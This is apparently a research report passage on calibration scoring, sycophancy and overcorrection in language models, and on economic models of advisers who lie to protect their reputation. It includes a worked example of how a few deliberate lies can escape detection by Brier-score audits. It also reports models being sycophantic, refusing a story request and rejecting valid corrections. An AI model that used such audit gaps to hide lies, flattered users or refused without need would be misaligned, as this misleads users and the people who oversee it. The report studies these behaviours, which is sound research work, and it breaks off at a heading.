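Kalai and colleagues, who argued that benchmarks reward guessing, proposed a remedy that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Each test question would state the penalty for a mistake. In the 2025 version of the proposal, the question would include an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and stated them in the instructions.

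Developers had penalized errors before, but usually without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on how large the penalty is, with higher penalties favoring more cautious models. If the penalty is stated in the instructions, one model can score best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues want stated penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a few specialized hallucination tests would do little to change incentives.

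RLCR's reward is the penalty rule averaged over random thresholds. If the threshold *t* is drawn with probability density proportional to 1 − *t*, so that low thresholds are more likely, and the system answers whenever its stated confidence *q* exceeds *t*, then a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² on average and a wrong one earns −*q*². These are the rewards RLCR gives. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward meeting their condition is an average of this kind, apart from a fixed bonus. A confidence report that does well under RLCR would therefore serve a user well across a range of stakes.

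Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They checked whether a stated penalty would let a model score higher with a simple safeguard, in which it answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a company trying to maximize its score would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

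All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, each had a negative score at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

Adoption seems partial so far. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. That removes the reward for wild guesses, but it sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent on every question, however much a mistake would harm the user.

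Small open models hardly use the stated threshold when deciding whether to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain," they abstained on 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have made the models more cautious.

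Poor self-knowledge does not explain this. Even when Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. An evaluator who saw only the 91 percent might have concluded that the models were weighing the risk of error, when they were mostly reacting to the mention of abstaining.

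Training on stated penalties failed at first too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a different threshold with each training question, but its refusal rate still did not depend on the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which usually cancels the size of the penalty, as it does in abstention training. Once they removed that step, very large penalties could dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds without changing the best decision on each question.

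The model trained from Qwen3-4B did respond to the stated accuracy target. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The training clearly succeeded in getting this one model to adjust its caution on request, but a user who asked for 90 percent accuracy got about 81, so stating a target does not guarantee that accuracy.

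### Ten lies in a thousand answers

If these methods made a system perfectly calibrated, a listener would know how much to rely on its claims on average, but would still know little about whether it sometimes lies.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, each with 80 percent confidence, and 800 are right. A right answer has a Brier score of 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64, so the mean is 0.160. If the system replaced ten of the answers, chosen at random, with deliberate falsehoods stated with 95 percent confidence, each falsehood would score about 0.90 and the expected mean would rise to 0.167. The standard error of the mean over 1,000 answers is about 0.0076, so the lies raise the score by roughly one standard error. An honest system would do at least that badly by chance in about one test out of six.

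An auditor could do better by grouping the answers by stated confidence, since ten claims at 95 percent that all proved false would stand out. But the system could state its lies at 80 percent, like its other answers. The mean score would then be about 0.165, and the expected number of wrong answers would rise from 200 to 208, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 13. A larger test would eventually reveal the excess, though it could not distinguish ten lies from ten additional honest mistakes.

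Slightly misreported confidence is even harder to detect. By the formula above, misreporting a probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the distortion. If the insurance chatbot is 90 percent sure that a policy excludes flood damage and says 80 percent, its expected score worsens by only 0.01. If it did this on 100 of the 1,000 answers, the mean score would rise by 0.001, far too little to notice. The penalty for misreporting vanishes smoothly at the true probability, which makes the Brier score proper but also keeps the penalty for small distortions very low.

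The score is better at discouraging lies than at revealing them. Under RLCR's reward, an honest answer with an 80 percent chance of being right receives 0.64 on average, while a falsehood stated with 95 percent confidence receives −0.90. Training penalizes every lie it checks, even when there are too few to show in an average, but it doesn't penalize lies on unchecked questions.

### What the grader can check

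A proper score rewards a model for reporting the probability that the *grader* will mark its answer right, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match with a stored answer, so a correct reply in different words could count as wrong. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten because of its wording, a model that is certain of a fact scores best by reporting 90 percent confidence. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors of this kind can affect a model's confidence.

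A mistake in the answer key does more harm. Suppose the key contains a popular misconception, and the system has good evidence against it. The system earns the highest reward by repeating the misconception with certainty. A mathematically proper score then trains the system to depart from its own best estimate, and it gains more from doing so as it gets better at predicting the key.

Many of the questions on which people most want candor have no answer key. A forecast can be scored after the event, but nobody can look up whether a business plan is sound or an insurance policy suits a particular family. Such advice is often partly right, while RLCR and the stated penalties both require each answer to be marked right or wrong. Developers can ask human raters to do the marking, but the system then scores best by predicting what the raters will accept, so a confident reply that flatters their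 opinions can score well again.

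## Disagreement that does not track the user's mistakes

A developer with an answer key can check a system's disagreements as well as its stated confidence, by comparing how often it contradicts users who are wrong with how often it contradicts users who are right. Disagreement is *selective* if the system contradicts mistaken users much more often than correct ones. *Overcorrection* happens when training against sycophancy makes a system resist correct users as well.

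### Why a test needs users who are right

Suppose 20 of every 100 users who make a claim to a chatbot are wrong. Before training, the chatbot contradicts 40 percent of the mistaken users and 10 percent of the correct ones. That is eight people in each group, so a user it contradicts has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. Training could raise the share of mistaken users the chatbot contradicts to 70 percent in two ways.

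| Invented example | Contradicts mistaken users | Contradicts correct users | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a user who hears "no" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| After selective training | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% |
| After indiscriminate training | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 30% |

Indiscriminate training made the chatbot contradict users more often by 30 percentage points, both when they were wrong (from 40 to 70 percent) and when they were right (from 10 to 40 percent). The gap between the two rates didn't change, so the chatbot separates the two groups no better than before. But the ratio between them fell from 4 to 1.75, so a contradiction is now weaker evidence that the user is wrong. If training had instead doubled both rates, to 80 and 20 percent, the ratio would have stayed at 4 and a contradiction would have been just as strong evidence as before.

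A test that includes only mistaken users can't detect disagreement that doesn't track the user's mistakes. Both kinds of training raise the score on such a test from 40 to 70 percent, and a program that told everybody they were wrong would get full marks. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) makes this point using Richard Willis's 1965 distinction between independence and anticonformity. An independent person judges each claim on its merits and an anticonformist refuses to go along with others, so both disagree whenever the others are wrong.

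In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) recorded Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activations when it agreed and when it disagreed with users, then added the difference between the two during later replies to push the model toward disagreement. Before this change, the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Afterward, its agreement with such claims collapsed, but its agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20 percent. A test using only false claims would have missed this side effect, because the model hardly ever agreed with those even before the change.

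Testing both sides also helps on questions that have no right answer. The model agreed 90 percent of the time with a user who said books are better than movies, and it disagreed about as often with a user who preferred movies, so its agreement was probably not flattery.

### Rejecting valid corrections

In many tests the model answers first and the user then objects. A model that keeps its answer therefore contradicts the user, who is mistaken only if that answer was right.

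Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models accept corrections from users who are right (*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*). They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, had the user suggest the correct answer but add "I am not sure," and counted how often the model accepted it. The models were versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters each.

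The paper that introduced SMART compares it with other remedies for sycophancy, including a prompt to think step by step and fine-tuning, or further training, on artificial examples of disagreement with false claims. SMART has the model explore many lines of reasoning and rewards each step according to how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. It adds a reward if the final answer is right.

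| Method | Valid corrections accepted, Llama 2 | Valid corrections accepted, Mistral | Valid corrections accepted, Qwen2.5 | Accuracy when the user made a false claim, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| GRPO, rewarding final answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

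The fine-tuned models rejected most valid corrections. With the step-by-step prompt, the models accepted many more of them, but mainly because they agreed with almost anything. Qwen2.5's accuracy against false claims was 7.5 percent with that prompt. For Qwen2.5, SMART did best at both accepting valid corrections and resisting false claims, so a method can reduce sycophancy without making a model stubborn.

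Beigi and colleagues don't give acceptance rates for the untreated models, so we can't tell from their test how much of the stubbornness came from fine-tuning. The nearest comparison is the step-by-step prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

The test also counts a user's correction as valid because it matches the answer key, although the user gave no reason and admitted being unsure. A model with good reasons for its own answer might sensibly keep it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support the model had at the time, since it doesn't have the answer key. By that standard, a fairer test of stubbornness would give the model evidence for the correction.

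### Pressure and evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of answer change in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model had answered correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask "Are you sure?" They counted a switch to a wrong answer as *unsupported yielding*. When the model had answered wrongly, they gave it a short passage supporting the correct answer and counted a switch to that answer as *rational updating*. For a question about what Magdeburg is the capital of, the passage described the city as the capital of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt.

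The experiments used four open models with three to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and PopQA covers obscure people, places and works. EX-FEVER contains claims to be judged true or false, and AQuA contains algebra problems.

Before any further training, three of the models gave up 50 to 74 percent of their correct answers, averaged over the datasets, when a user pushed back without offering evidence. Qwen3 gave up only 17 percent. Yet the models were less likely to correct a wrong answer when the evidence came from a user. They corrected 54 to 64 percent of their wrong answers when given a passage labeled as a reference note, and those rates fell by 7 to 15 points when the user presented the same passage as a personal opinion.

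Ma and colleagues then trained the models by direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. In the anti-pressure data, the preferred reply kept a correct answer when the user objected. In the updating data, it accepted the evidence. Joint training combined the two. These are the changes for Llama-3.1, in percentage points:

| Training and dataset | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's version |
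|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pressure, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Anti-pressure, AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Anti-pressure, TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Anti-pressure, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Joint, EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Joint, AQuA | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| Joint, TruthfulQA | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Joint, PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the untrained model had yielded to pressure 91.2 percent of the time and updated on reference notes 79.9 percent of the time. If its rates on the test questions were similar, the trained model still yielded about 58 percent of the time but updated only about 26 percent of the time. It would then be both overcorrected and sycophantic, giving way to a bare objection more than twice as often as to a correct reference note. A test that measured only yielding would have shown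 a large success without revealing the drop in updating.

One possible reason is that every anti-pressure example in the training data favors keeping the original answer, so "never change your answer" fits the examples as well as "change it only for good reasons." But training doesn't always teach the cruder rule, as Llama-3.1's improvement on all three measures on PopQA shows.

Anti-pressure training made the two Llama models and Gemma yield less on all four datasets, but in nine of the twelve model-dataset pairs, at least one measure of updating got worse. The nine include small losses, such as Llama-3.1's 3-point drop on TruthfulQA, where the test had only 120 questions. Qwen3 seldom yielded before the training, but yielded more on every dataset afterward.

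Joint training removed nearly all the damage to Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER while keeping most of the reduction in yielding. It was less reliable elsewhere. In seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, one measure improved while another got worse.

Developers can also balance the training data when users only state opinions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a design that pairs each trivia question with one user who suggests a wrong answer and another who suggests the right one. Training favors disagreement with the mistaken user and agreement with the correct one, so a model can't succeed by always disagreeing.

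### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

Yielding and updating may be hard to separate because they depend on some of the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues estimated which neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) did most to shift a model between the right and the wrong answer. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding on TruthfulQA were also among the top 50 for updating, whereas two random sets of 50 would share almost none. On average, pressure and evidence also shifted the model's activations in similar directions. These directions were least similar on PopQA for all four models, which may help explain why Llama-3.1 could improve on both behaviors there.

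The shared components may partly reflect a response to follow-up messages in general, because Ma and colleagues compared conversations that contained a follow-up with conversations that had none.

Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they removed parts of the models and measured the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they looked for parameters that supported sycophantic answers but mattered little for ordinary ones, and set 1,000 of them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and wording, and general abilities hardly changed. But the models also responded less to experts, reference works and search tools, including when these sources pointed to the correct answer.

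They then repeated the search using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 selected parameters were the same as before. Repeating the original search on new samples of sycophancy examples reproduced 70 to 85 percent of the original selection, so the two behaviors rely on some of the same parameters, but not all.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a form of ordinary updating that gives too much weight to the user's word. They also tested this on frontier models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna). The same wrong answer influenced the models more when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source than when the user proposed it. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

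Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would read the reply. If the models were trying to please the user, they should then have agreed less, but the change made little difference. An unsupported claim still moved the models more when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party. Training on human approval could have led the models to give users' claims this extra weight, even if they aren't seeking approval in a given conversation.

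On this account, reducing sycophancy is an incomplete training goal. Developers also have to decide how much weight a model should give a user's claims, with and without evidence. Otherwise, training may lead the model to give less weight to everything it reads.

### Time to work out who is right

A mistaken user and a correct one can send the same message, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model can't tell from the message whether the user is right, so it has to check its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how much the result depends on the model having space to check.

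Lee gave open models multiple-choice questions, sent that challenge after every answer, and limited the length of the reply before recording the final answer. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
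|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

With long replies, the challenge improved accuracy in all three settings. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B kept 91.6 percent of its right answers with short replies and 86.4 percent with long ones, so a test using only mistaken users would have favored the short replies. That test would not have measured the share of wrong answers the model corrected, which more than tripled with long replies.

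Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the break-even accuracy was about 59 percent with short replies and 76 percent with long ones. The model started at 66 percent, so the same challenge lowered its accuracy with short replies and raised it with long ones. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so it has to be more selective about which answers it changes for challenges to help.

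Lee argues that the tension between resisting pressure and accepting correction is partly an artifact of cutting models off before they finish reasoning. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, adjusting its activations to stop it from abandoning right answers also reduced how often it accepted corrections, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. But Lee didn't repeat this adjustment on Qwen3-4B with full replies, or train the models against sycophancy. Longer replies might not prevent the losses that Ma and colleagues found after training.

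Reasoning also helps only when it can affect the answer. Hussain and Nielbo told 23 open models that several other models unanimously disagreed with them. They tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity, all of which required an immediate answer, and none made the models more selective about which suggestions they accepted. The strongest prompt, which asked the model to reflect, helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers on MMLU but reduced their acceptance of correct suggestions by 15.3 points.

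Prompting a chatbot to reason first improved both measures on mathematics and physical science, by 7.2 and 9.6 points. It had no clear effect on either measure in subjects that mostly require recall. A chatbot can catch its own addition error by reasoning, but it usually can't work out when a town's railway station opened. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer would help with recall questions, though they didn't test this.

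A model with no information about who is right can't disagree selectively. This may explain a result in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, where Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored a certain answer. On factual questions, the models followed correct suggestions 40.2 percent of the time and misleading ones 31.8 percent. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 percent.

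Kim and Flanigan interpret this as a failure specific to moral judgment. But before any suggestion, the models matched the dataset's moral labels only 50.3 percent of the time on two-option questions, about the same as guessing. Their "right" and "wrong" starting answers therefore differed mostly by chance, so equal rates would be expected. The result provides little evidence about how models handle moral questions on which they have a settled view.

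### From small models to frontier systems

Some users complain that current assistants push back too much. *I used to love Claude* (Android Authority, 2026) describes Claude refusing to help with a story in which aliens deliver texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude cooperated when given the same prompts in a new conversation. When the writer later tried to provoke resistance, only one of about six chats produced any real pushback.

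This anecdote is mostly about refusals and moral caution, and it doesn't show how often Claude contradicts users who are right about a fact. Caleb Horn's complaint about models that quibble with correct claims is more relevant, but he didn't count cases either.

Controlled tests show large differences among frontier models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave some of their eleven proprietary models an arithmetic task with known answers, then had a user object. When the user mildly disputed its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones, largely by redoing the calculation. Only 15 percent of its replies showed working when nobody objected, but 70 to 91 percent did under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer.

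Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new calculation. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often each model changed its answer would not have distinguished this behavior from Sonnet's corrections.

A model that looks resistant to sycophancy can also be hard to correct. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5. When the source was described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Half the suggestions corrected a wrong answer and half replaced a right one, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54 percent of the trustworthy sources' correct suggestions, while Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 percent of their false ones. Telling the frontier models not to defer to users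 also made them less willing to follow credible sources, and the two effects were closely correlated.

The direct evidence that *training* against sycophancy causes overcorrection comes from much smaller models. Ma and colleagues trained each model on 233 to 1,006 anti-pressure examples, and they caution that larger proprietary systems may behave differently. Frontier developers can use more varied data and let their models reason at greater length. Larger models may also be better at telling who is right. Among Kim and Flanigan's nine models, those with higher factual accuracy tended to be more selective about which suggestions they followed on factual questions, though two Qwen3 models with above-average accuracy followed misleading suggestions more often than correct ones.

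The size of the losses on EX-FEVER is therefore a poor guide to what has happened in Claude or ChatGPT. The risk is more likely to apply to them, because instructions against sycophancy also reduced useful updating in frontier models. To measure how much training has contributed, researchers would need both rates for the same model before and after training against sycophancy, and outside researchers usually can't obtain the earlier version.

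## Honest advisers who distort advice to protect their reputation

Even without training against sycophancy, an adviser may contradict people who are right. She may do it deliberately and with good intentions, so that people will believe her next time. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the standard account. Its example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policymaker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action even though she believes it is a mistake.

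Morris writes about human advisers and doesn't mention AI. The version below applies his model to sycophancy by making the biased adviser a flatterer.

### What a reputation is worth

A listener has made a claim that is equally likely to be right or wrong and must decide how far to rely on it. An adviser examines the claim and forms a private opinion, which is correct 80 percent of the time. She then says "you are right" or "you are wrong." Her choice of message has no direct effect on her payoff, which makes this *cheap talk*. The listener acts, finds out whether the claim was right, and revises their opinion of the adviser. Then she advises the same listener on a second, unrelated claim.

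The adviser is either well-meaning and wants the listener to decide as accurately as possible, or a flatterer who wants the listener to feel as sure as possible, whatever the truth is. Her *reputation* is the probability the listener assigns to her being well-meaning. A well-meaning adviser isn't always honest in this report's sense, because she may say something she doesn't believe if it will make her more useful later.

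On the second claim, neither kind of adviser has a reputation left to protect. The well-meaning one says what she thinks, and the flatterer says "you are right" every time. Only a well-meaning adviser ever says "you are wrong," so those words lower the listener's probability that the claim is right from 0.5 to 0.2. "You are right" could come from either. If λ is the adviser's reputation and γ is the accuracy of her opinion, Bayes' rule gives

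probability that the claim is right after "you are right" = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

At a reputation of 0.5, this probability is (0.5 + 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.60. At 0.9, it is (0.1 + 0.72) / 1.1 ≈ 0.75. Morris measures the listener's loss as the squared difference between this probability and the truth, which is the Brier score.

| Reputation of a well-meaning adviser | Listener's probability after "you are right" | Listener's expected squared error |
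|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 |

Even an adviser with no vanity and no job to lose has a reason to care about her reputation, because listeners make worse decisions when they doubt her.

### Agreement lowers a reputation even when it is correct

Suppose the adviser's reputation is 50 percent, meaning the listener thinks she is equally likely to be well-meaning or a flatterer. The listener expects a well-meaning adviser to say what she thinks and a flatterer always to agree.

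| The adviser says | The claim turns out to be | Reputation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| "You are right" | Right | 44% |
| "You are right" | Wrong | 17% |
| "You are wrong" | Right or wrong | 100% |

Agreement lowers her reputation even when she is correct, because a flatterer agrees with every right claim and a well-meaning adviser with only 80 percent of them. Disagreement raises it even when she is mistaken. Morris proves that agreement always lowers a reputation and disagreement always raises it in any equilibrium where the first piece of advice is informative. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own behavior alone.)

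Suppose a well-meaning adviser believes the first claim is right. If she says "you are wrong," the listener will give the claim a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the expected squared error on it will rise from 0.20 to 0.52. But her reputation will rise to 100 percent, which will cut the expected error on the second claim from 0.186 to 0.160. The lie adds 0.32 to the first error and removes 0.026 from the second, so it is worthwhile only if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first. If the two matter equally, she tells the truth.

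If the second decision matters enough, she will stop being honest. Suppose she starts saying "you are wrong" about half the claims she believes are right. A listener who expects this will learn less from either answer, and will give the claim a probability of 0.40 after "you are wrong" and 0.56 after "you are right." A false "you are wrong" is now less misleading, so the loss from it falls from 0.32 to 0.10 and she has more reason to lie.

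The flatterer's incentives change as well. Suppose the flatterer cares equally about both claims and can see that the first is wrong. Agreeing used to raise the listener's probability by 0.40 immediately and reduce the flatterer's influence over the second claim by 0.26. Now it raises the probability by only 0.16 and reduces that influence by 0.28, so the flatterer does better to say "you are wrong" too. Morris proves that when the second decision is important enough, the only equilibrium left for the first claim is one where the advice conveys no information, so the listener stays at 0.5 whatever the adviser says.

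This reverses the lesson of Spence's model, where a stronger desire to stand out helps the more productive workers do so, because education is harder for the others. A false "you are wrong" does harm only because the listener believes it, and the listener believes it less as it becomes more common. Morris's result guarantees this loss of information only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones. A longer relationship doesn't reliably prevent the loss, because a patient adviser loses little by lying early to earn a good reputation sooner, even though telling the truth would eventually earn one.

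### Discipline, sorting and political correctness

Morris then asks whether the listener would be better off not judging advisers by their past advice. Judging them helps the listener in two ways. A flatterer who wants to be believed later will sometimes admit that a claim is wrong (the *discipline effect*), and the listener learns whom to trust (the *sorting effect*). In the example where the well-meaning adviser tells the truth and the flatterer always agrees, sorting lowers the listener's average squared error on the second claim from 0.220 to 0.213.

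The *political correctness effect* is the harm from a well-meaning adviser misreporting what she believes. If her first piece of advice becomes worthless, the listener's error on that claim rises from 0.22 to 0.25. The listener also loses the benefits of discipline and sorting, because answers unrelated to the claim provide no information about the adviser. Judging advisers by past advice therefore helps the listener as long as well-meaning advisers keep telling the truth, and only does harm once their advice carries no information. Between these extremes, any of the three effects can be the largest.

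### Conditions that keep the adviser truthful

Morris assumes that the listener can't pay the adviser for being correct. Such a payment would give the adviser a reason to say "you are right" regardless of the effect on her reputation. A training reward based on an answer key gives an AI the same kind of incentive.

The result also depends on everyone suspecting the same bias. If the listener thinks an adviser is as likely to be a habitual contrarian as a flatterer, "you are wrong" is no longer the safe answer, and there is always an equilibrium where the well-meaning adviser tells the truth. But this holds only when there are two possible answers. With more, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle, away from both suspected biases, and a chatbot's middle answer would often be a hedge.

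It also helps if the adviser dislikes lying, because that dislike doesn't weaken as lies become common. Evidence can help too, since an adviser who can later prove what she saw would protect her reputation by reporting it truthfully.

However, an adviser who can't fabricate evidence may still withhold it. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models an adviser who can reveal a fact or stay silent. If biased advisers are more likely to find such facts, revealing one hurts the adviser's reputation. When reputation matters enough, both biased and unbiased advisers may stay silent, even about a fact that would lead the listener to a decision they all prefer. Orzach proposes that advisers commit publicly to a disclosure rule before they see the facts, as researchers do when they register which results they will report. Full disclosure is then possible if advisers value their reputations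 enough.

### People avoid the suspicious recommendation

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a similar incentive on 80 students. An adviser knew which of two projects, A or B, was better for a client and recommended one. The client could accept the recommendation or take an outside option that earned the adviser nothing.

When clients knew that the adviser earned the same from both projects, advisers recommended B over a better A about 10 percent of the time. In another version, clients knew only that there was an even chance that the adviser earned more from A. Advisers who in fact earned the same from both recommended B over a better A 51 percent of the time. They did this more often in later rounds, so they seem to have learned that clients distrusted recommendations of A.

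Clients didn't clearly allow for this distortion. They accepted 72 percent of recommendations of B, whereas accepting about 66 percent would have maximized their expected earnings. The advisers weren't well-meaning in Morris's sense, because they wanted the client to accept a recommendation, and looking unbiased benefited them immediately rather than in a later round. The experiment is good evidence that people distort advice to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't show that they would do so purely for the listener's benefit.

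### Saying the suspicious thing to look sincere

Advisers can also protect their reputation by making the suspicious statements that other well-meaning advisers avoid, since this might make them seem especially sincere. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) models a well-meaning expert who sometimes takes the unpopular position, against her own belief, to show that she isn't manipulative. When some advisers are flatterers, the suspicious statement is "you are right," so an adviser using this strategy agrees with a listener she knows is wrong.

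Chen and Ishida add a third claim and a truthful adviser to Morris's model. The truthful adviser always says what she believes, perhaps because she gives no thought to the future or finds lying too unpleasant. For simplicity, they assume that every adviser knows for certain whether each claim is right.

Suppose the first claim is wrong. The truthful adviser says so. The flatterer usually says "you are wrong" too, in order to seem truthful and be believed about the second claim. The well-meaning adviser can then distinguish herself from most flatterers by saying "you are right."

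In an invented example with 100 advisers, 80 are truthful, 10 are well-meaning and 10 are flatterers. The flatterers say "you are wrong" 95 percent of the time. They then make up about 11 percent of the advisers who say "you are wrong" but only 5 percent of those who say "you are right."

Distinguishing herself this way means that the well-meaning adviser's advice on the second claim gives the listener no information, because the listener soon learns that the first claim was wrong and that the adviser therefore can't be the truthful kind. On the third claim, she no longer has a reason to lie, and the listener trusts her more than before. Chen and Ishida prove that this equilibrium exists if truthful advisers are common enough and the third decision matters enough to the well-meaning adviser. Their proof also makes the strong assumption that there is no upper limit to what the listener can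 gain when a claim is right.

This strategy can't work with only two claims, even if the model includes truthful advisers. The well-meaning adviser and the truthful one behave identically on the last claim, so the listener cares only about the chance that the adviser is a flatterer. If falsely saying "you are right" about the first claim lowered that chance, the flatterer would want to say it even more than the well-meaning adviser, since the flatterer also benefits immediately from agreeing. Every flatterer would then agree, and the listener would know that anyone who said "you are wrong" wasn't a flatterer. A third claim changes this because the flatterer may care most about being believed on the second claim, while the well-meaning adviser is willing to wait for the third.

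The listener gets worse advice on the first two claims and better advice on the third. In the example Chen and Ishida use to study this trade-off, the expected value of the third decision is inversely proportional to the chance that the adviser is a flatterer, so lowering that chance from 10 to 5 percent doubles the value. The distortion helps the listener overall if the first two decisions hardly matter and flatterers care far more about the second claim than the third. Nearly all flatterers then say "you are wrong" about the first claim, so false agreement is a very good sign that the adviser means well.

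*Good Lies* (2019) finds a different condition. Lies can help a listener who cares enough about future decisions, but only if they come mainly from biased experts pursuing their own interests rather than from unbiased experts trying to prove themselves. Whether a well-meaning adviser's lies are useful therefore seems to depend on details of the model that a listener would seldom know. A listener also can't correct for the lies by always discounting disagreement, because Morris's adviser disagrees too often, while Chen and Ishida's agrees too often.

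### Whether users hold agreement against a chatbot

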